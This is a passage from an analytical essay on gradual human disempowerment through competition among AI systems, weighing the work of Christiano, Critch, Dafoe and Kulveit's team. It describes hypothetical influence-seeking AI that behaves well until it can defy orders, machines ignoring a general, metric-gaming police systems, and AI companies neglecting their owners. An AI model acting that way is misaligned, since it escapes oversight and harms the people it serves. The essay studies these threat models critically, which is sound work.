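3. No company or state can accept that disadvantage alone without losing ground.
4. The competitors fail to agree that all of them will accept it.
5. Once people have handed over enough decisions, they can't take them back.

If all five claims are true, humans permanently lose control of their future even though every machine obeys its operator. The pressure to adapt is familiar from ordinary business and war. It is much harder to show that coordination would fail and that the loss of control would be permanent.

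### What the early texts supplied

The agendas of 2018 and 2019 described most of the pressure but not the permanence.

| Step | Closest statement in the early texts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting brings power | Dafoe's sentence on value erosion | How quickly this happens |
| Human decisions become a disadvantage | Robert Work's remark about rivals at machine speed, quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Anything outside warfare |
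| No actor can bear the cost alone | Dafoe on races, and Askell and colleagues on companies | Human control, since both wrote mainly about safety |
| Coordination fails | Dafoe's conditions for easy cooperation, most of which AI did not meet | A claim that it will fail |
| The handover is permanent | Nothing in either agenda | The whole step |

Bostrom's 2004 essay had already suggested that the loss could be permanent, and *Gradual Disempowerment* traces the idea back to a list of existential risks he published in 2002. One entry is a future in which "our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that early choices might determine whether it happened.

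### Two countries growing at different rates

Suppose that two equally rich countries both have AI systems that obey them. One lets the systems make nearly all decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 8 per cent.

| Years | Faster country's wealth | Slower country's wealth | Slower country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
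| 25 | 11 | 7 | 39% |
| 50 | 117 | 47 | 29% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 2,200 | 14% |

A small difference in growth compounds, as it does for the two societies used to illustrate Bostrom's essay. After a century, the slower-growing country has about a seventh of the total and may be unable to defend itself.

This result assumes that the countries never coordinate. If both kept people in charge, each would keep half of the total, but both would grow more slowly. After 50 years, each would be 47 times as rich as at the start instead of 117 times.

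It also assumes that no wealth passes between them. If the faster-growing country gave up about 0.9 per cent of its wealth each year, the two would stay equally wealthy forever. A government can tax companies in this way, but nobody can impose such a tax on a powerful state.

Finally, the example assumes that human involvement always slows growth by the same amount. If this effect disappeared after 20 years, perhaps because the slower country found a quicker way to supervise its systems, that country's share would settle at 41 per cent. If the effect were larger, so that the slower country grew by only 5 per cent a year, its share would fall to 9 per cent after 50 years.

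The example supports the first three steps of the argument, but it assumes that coordination fails and doesn't address whether the loss of control would be permanent. The faster country could put people back in charge at any time and would lose only two percentage points of growth.

### Why the cost of human involvement might rise

Faster machines don't make people much faster at making decisions. Suppose a company takes ten hours to prepare a decision and a manager takes one hour to approve it. Skipping the approval saves 9 per cent of the time. If AI cuts the preparation to six minutes, the approval takes up most of the total time, and a rival that skips it decides 11 times as fast.

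The disadvantage of being slow may also depend on how fast other companies work. In a 2023 paper that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies, because those deals close sooner. Customers who plan by the month can tolerate a supplier that takes two days to approve an order, but customers who plan by the minute can't.

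However, a company can keep people in control without asking them to approve everything. Managers can set the rules, review a sample of decisions, and approve only those that would be hard to undo. These methods cost much less, so the growth gap might be far smaller than two points. One of the main disagreements about the argument is whether they would preserve real control.

### Christiano's essays of 2019

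Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people might gradually lose control. In the first, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, but remains less useful for goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. A police force might then reduce complaints by hiding its failures, and a company might raise profits by manipulating customers.

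People notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct. Christiano thought some states might "really put on the brakes" but would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. He thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second scenario, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence, and stop when a war or disaster makes it impossible for people to recover. Machines might ignore a general's order, for example.

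Christiano's essay includes both the disadvantage of acting alone and the permanence of the result, but its AI systems are not controllable. He introduced the essay's two problems as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The machines that ignore generals are plainly not aligned in this sense. The police system is harder to classify because it does what its measure rewards. But a police chief who asks for fewer reported crimes presumably wants less crime, and a system that hides crimes isn't trying to reduce it.

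In September of the same year, Christiano discussed an idea that counts against the argument. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, each group should end up with about as much as the AI. Humans would then keep about 99 per cent. Christiano credited this reasoning to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

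The same reasoning applies to the two countries. If the slower one has equally good and obedient AI, it can copy the faster one's methods and instruct its systems to build up wealth while leaving people with the final say over how that wealth is used. It would then grow at nearly 10 per cent. On this view, competition removes human control only where people can't copy a successful strategy without giving up control.

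Keeping humans in control may sometimes put a country at a disadvantage. A government that insists on understanding its military plans can't copy a rival that uses plans nobody understands. People also need food, clean air and safety, so an enemy can threaten them in ways that wouldn't affect machines. But these are specific weaknesses, and a country might be able to protect itself against some of them without giving up much.

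### Critch's production web

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and David Krueger considered situations in which many people instruct many AI systems. Making each system serve its own user would not be enough to make the combined result safe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told several stories of human extinction for which no single person or machine is responsible.

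In the main story, companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate and eventually replace their managers and workers. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs no human suppliers.

The web also gives people plenty of cheap goods, so they are slow to object and harm is hard to prove in court. By the time they agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

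Critch told the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate instead of disappearing. They all end the same way because competition rewards any step that speeds up production, whoever takes it. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front.

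This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that changing one agent often leaves a risk roughly unchanged. Critch credited them for the idea of structural risk but thought they had paid little attention to the feedback that keeps such a process going. He also cited Dafoe's 2018 agenda, but for its remarks on errors in tightly connected systems rather than for value erosion.

The companies in Critch's scenario don't obey their owners. Their real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training has tuned for productive business, so they unsurprisingly neglect shareholders. An AI that faithfully served its company's shareholders would presumably pay them when they asked and try to protect their drinking water.

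A small change brings the story closer to controllable AI. Suppose a company's board meets its AI chief executive every week. The meetings slow the company down, so the board orders the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will gradually drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead because its competitors have already stopped meeting. Every board would prefer that they all kept the meetings. The AI has obeyed throughout, and the board begins to lose control by giving an informed order. The board can still call a meeting next week, though, so the revised story explains why people would hand over control but not why they could never recover it.

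In a 2024 post that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, with the handover most likely in the 2030s. This is a personal judgement, and it doesn't assume that every system remains controllable.

### What *Gradual Disempowerment* added

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including Krueger, published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.

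Companies need people as workers and customers, so they have reasons to give them some of what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and workers receive around 60 per cent of national income. States also depend on people, as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compared a state funded by taxes from AI companies to an oil-funded state, which can often ignore its citizens. They applied similar reasoning to culture. A destructive ideology has needed living followers to spread it, which has limited the damage it can do, but AI systems could keep it going without them.

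Kulveit and colleagues also explained why solving a problem in one area might cause trouble in another. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People then depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on them. Dafoe had discussed job losses and repression in separate parts of his chapter on domestic politics, and Kulveit and colleagues showed how one could make the other worse.

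The loss of control might be hard to see while it was happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore feel richest when it was still easiest to act. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

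Kulveit and colleagues came closer than earlier writers to assuming that AI systems are controllable. They wrote that society can drift away from human interests even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". But they also described AI systems that command a growing share of resources and outbid people for land and energy. The operator of a controllable system decides what it buys, so those passages fit the assumption only if they refer to companies and governments that their human leaders have in practice stopped directing.

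The paper's first version does not cite Dafoe's 2018 agenda or the Lawfare article. It cites Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism and a 2024 article he co-wrote on how competition between states affects how they treat their people. Krueger knew the term "structural risk", since he had recommended a primer on it in 2023. The paper therefore shares a source and some people with the agendas, but it is not presented as a continuation of them.

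"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a mostly conceptual argument. Kulveit and colleagues proposed ways to test it, such as tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation is becoming. The employment figures discussed earlier are a poor substitute for these measures, because people can lose influence while still employed, and those who lose their jobs can still vote.

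*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Its flowchart leads from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to live. The flowchart follows an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it organises the argument but adds no independent evidence.

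### Why couldn't people take control back?

In one answer, given on the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano compared mass delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees, who would together be much more powerful than humans. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them from reversing the decision. However, this assumes that the employees would want to stop them. If every system were controllable, each operator could switch theirs off.

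Lost skills are a better reason to think that dependence on AI would be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expected people and companies to stop investing in abilities that AI seemed likely to replace, even before it replaced them. A country whose hospitals had relied on AI for 30 years could not find enough doctors within a month, but it could train them over ten or twenty years, with AI as a teacher. Reversing this kind of dependence would therefore be slow and expensive, but possible.

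People might also lose the means to demand a change if employers and rulers came to need them less, as Dafoe suggested in 2022 they might. A government that needed its people less could restore human control but would have little reason to share its power. Even a government that wanted to share power might be afraid to slow down while a rival did not.

With controllable AI, whether the loss of control is permanent depends mainly on politics. The loss lasts if the people who could reverse it don't want to, or don't dare to while their rivals keep going. That is possible, but rulers die and alliances change, so calling the loss permanent is a stronger claim than calling it hard to reverse.

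### Would obedient AI warn its owners?

An AI system that serves a president faithfully should warn the president when a policy is likely to end in the loss of the country's power or in everyone's death. Leaders could act on such a warning out of self-interest, because their own lives and positions would be at stake. A few governments have authority over most of the leading AI and chip companies, so a small group might be able to impose limits. Their AI systems could help them find terms that each side prefers to continued competition, draft an agreement, and check whether everyone keeps it.

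A serious objection to stories in which competition among obedient systems kills everyone is that governments seem unlikely to ignore a clear and credible warning of extinction, especially if each rival's AI gave the same warning. Governments have avoided nuclear war partly because their leaders expected to suffer from it themselves.

The objection is weaker when the loss is slow. The ten coal-burning towns already know that they are harming themselves, but they lack a rule that binds all of them. In the growth example, a leader who governs the slower country for eight years sees its share fall only from 50 to 46 per cent, while the leader of the faster country sees its share rise. Neither has an urgent personal reason to compromise.

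An obedient AI adviser also works for one side. It might help its government bargain honestly, but might equally help it bluff or hide violations. Success at other work wouldn't show that its warnings about a real crisis were reliable, just as an AI's success in war games wouldn't.

### Can law and public resistance stop the process?

States already restrain competition with laws that bind every company in a market, such as bans on child labour. A similar law could require human approval for certain decisions, and taxes could spread the gains from automation.

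*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, raises the broader objection that scenarios such as *Gradual Disempowerment* describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks they leave out the resistance that major social change normally provokes, as people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

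Jedlička makes a similar complaint about a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity. The model assumes that only limited resources disrupt these systems. Because it leaves out any attempt by people to coordinate, it can't show that such attempts would fail.

The tobacco industry provides some evidence for both sides. Kulveit and colleagues used it as an example of companies that spend their wealth to influence government and culture. But the industry eventually lost much of that influence, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2021. This correction took decades, during which millions of people died, and it came from voters, courts and doctors whom the industry could not replace.

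Competition between countries is harder for law to address. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues added that the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues still recommended mandatory human oversight and taxes on income from AI, so Jedlička somewhat overstates how far they ignored resistance. But they expected limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

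How well law would work probably depends on how much human oversight reduces growth. If it reduced growth by a tenth of a percentage point, a large group of countries could accept it for a long time and refuse to trade with those that didn't. If it reduced growth by two points, countries would be much more tempted to leave the group. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the effect of oversight would probably differ between running a hospital and fighting a war.

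Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, but he doesn't claim that resistance would end well. His historical examples show that societies often change course. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but the examples can't show that people would win once governments and employers no longer needed them.

### What if one actor wins?

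The argument holds only if competition continues, but it can end. In the growth example, the faster-growing country holds 86 per cent of all wealth after a century. It could then conquer its rival or buy it out, and would no longer have to sacrifice anything to keep up. If its AI systems were controllable, its leaders could put people back in charge of as many decisions as they liked. Bostrom thought a single world authority might be the only remedy for some kinds of harmful competition.

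This would probably prevent the outcome in which nobody is in control. But the winner might be a small group that had gained power by removing everyone else from decisions and might not want to share it. Humanity as a whole could then no longer steer its future, although a few people could. That would still count as a lasting loss of control, as defined here, if the rest of humanity could never recover its influence. But the cause would be a tyranny with obedient machines, which is closer to the robust totalitarianism on Dafoe's list than to value erosion.

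Competition might also continue inside the winner's own borders. Ministries, companies and ambitious officials could keep automating to get ahead of one another. A strong central government could stop them more easily than rival states could stop each other, but only if it noticed the problem.

### Do owners keep control?

Each AI system has an owner, and a controllable system does what its owner intends. Replacing workers with these systems therefore seems to move power to owners rather than to machines. The owners would receive the income, choose the goals and decide when to stop. By the reasoning of the strategy-stealing assumption, they could also compete without giving up this control.

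In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge replied that ownership doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. This example shows that one class of owners can replace another, which is bad news for many of today's shareholders, but it doesn't show that owners in general would lose control to machines.

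A stronger reply is that owning shares might not keep people in control. A shareholder who can't follow a company's decisions must rely on an AI adviser to explain them and suggest new ones. A controllable adviser tells the truth when asked, but the shareholder still has to know what to ask. Shareholders also depend on courts and police to protect their property. If a government no longer needed its citizens, it might stop respecting their ownership.

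These replies leave most of the objection unanswered. If all AI systems remain controllable, people who own little are the most likely to lose control, while some owners or rulers probably keep a great deal of it. For most people, this loss could be as permanent as losing control to machines.

### Is AI aligned if its operator loses power?

People generally want to keep their power, so an AI system that satisfies its operator day to day while the operator gradually loses the ability to direct it might fail Christiano's test of whether the system is trying to do what the operator wants. If every such case counts as misalignment, humans cannot, by definition, lose control of aligned systems, and the solution is better alignment.

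This objection works well against Critch's original production web and the police force in *What failure looks like*, where the AI does something that its users would reject if they understood it. It works less well against the example of the board that cancels its weekly meetings. The board wants both to keep control and to stay in business, but it can't do both while its competitors automate. The AI has explained this choice and followed the board's decision. To call the AI misaligned, we would have to say that an aligned system must sometimes overrule an informed operator for the operator's own good, which would make the system less controllable.

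The board can turn its AI off but, like the commander facing an automated enemy, may lose too much by doing so. Engineers can make sure that the off switch works, but reducing the losses from using it requires an agreement with competitors.
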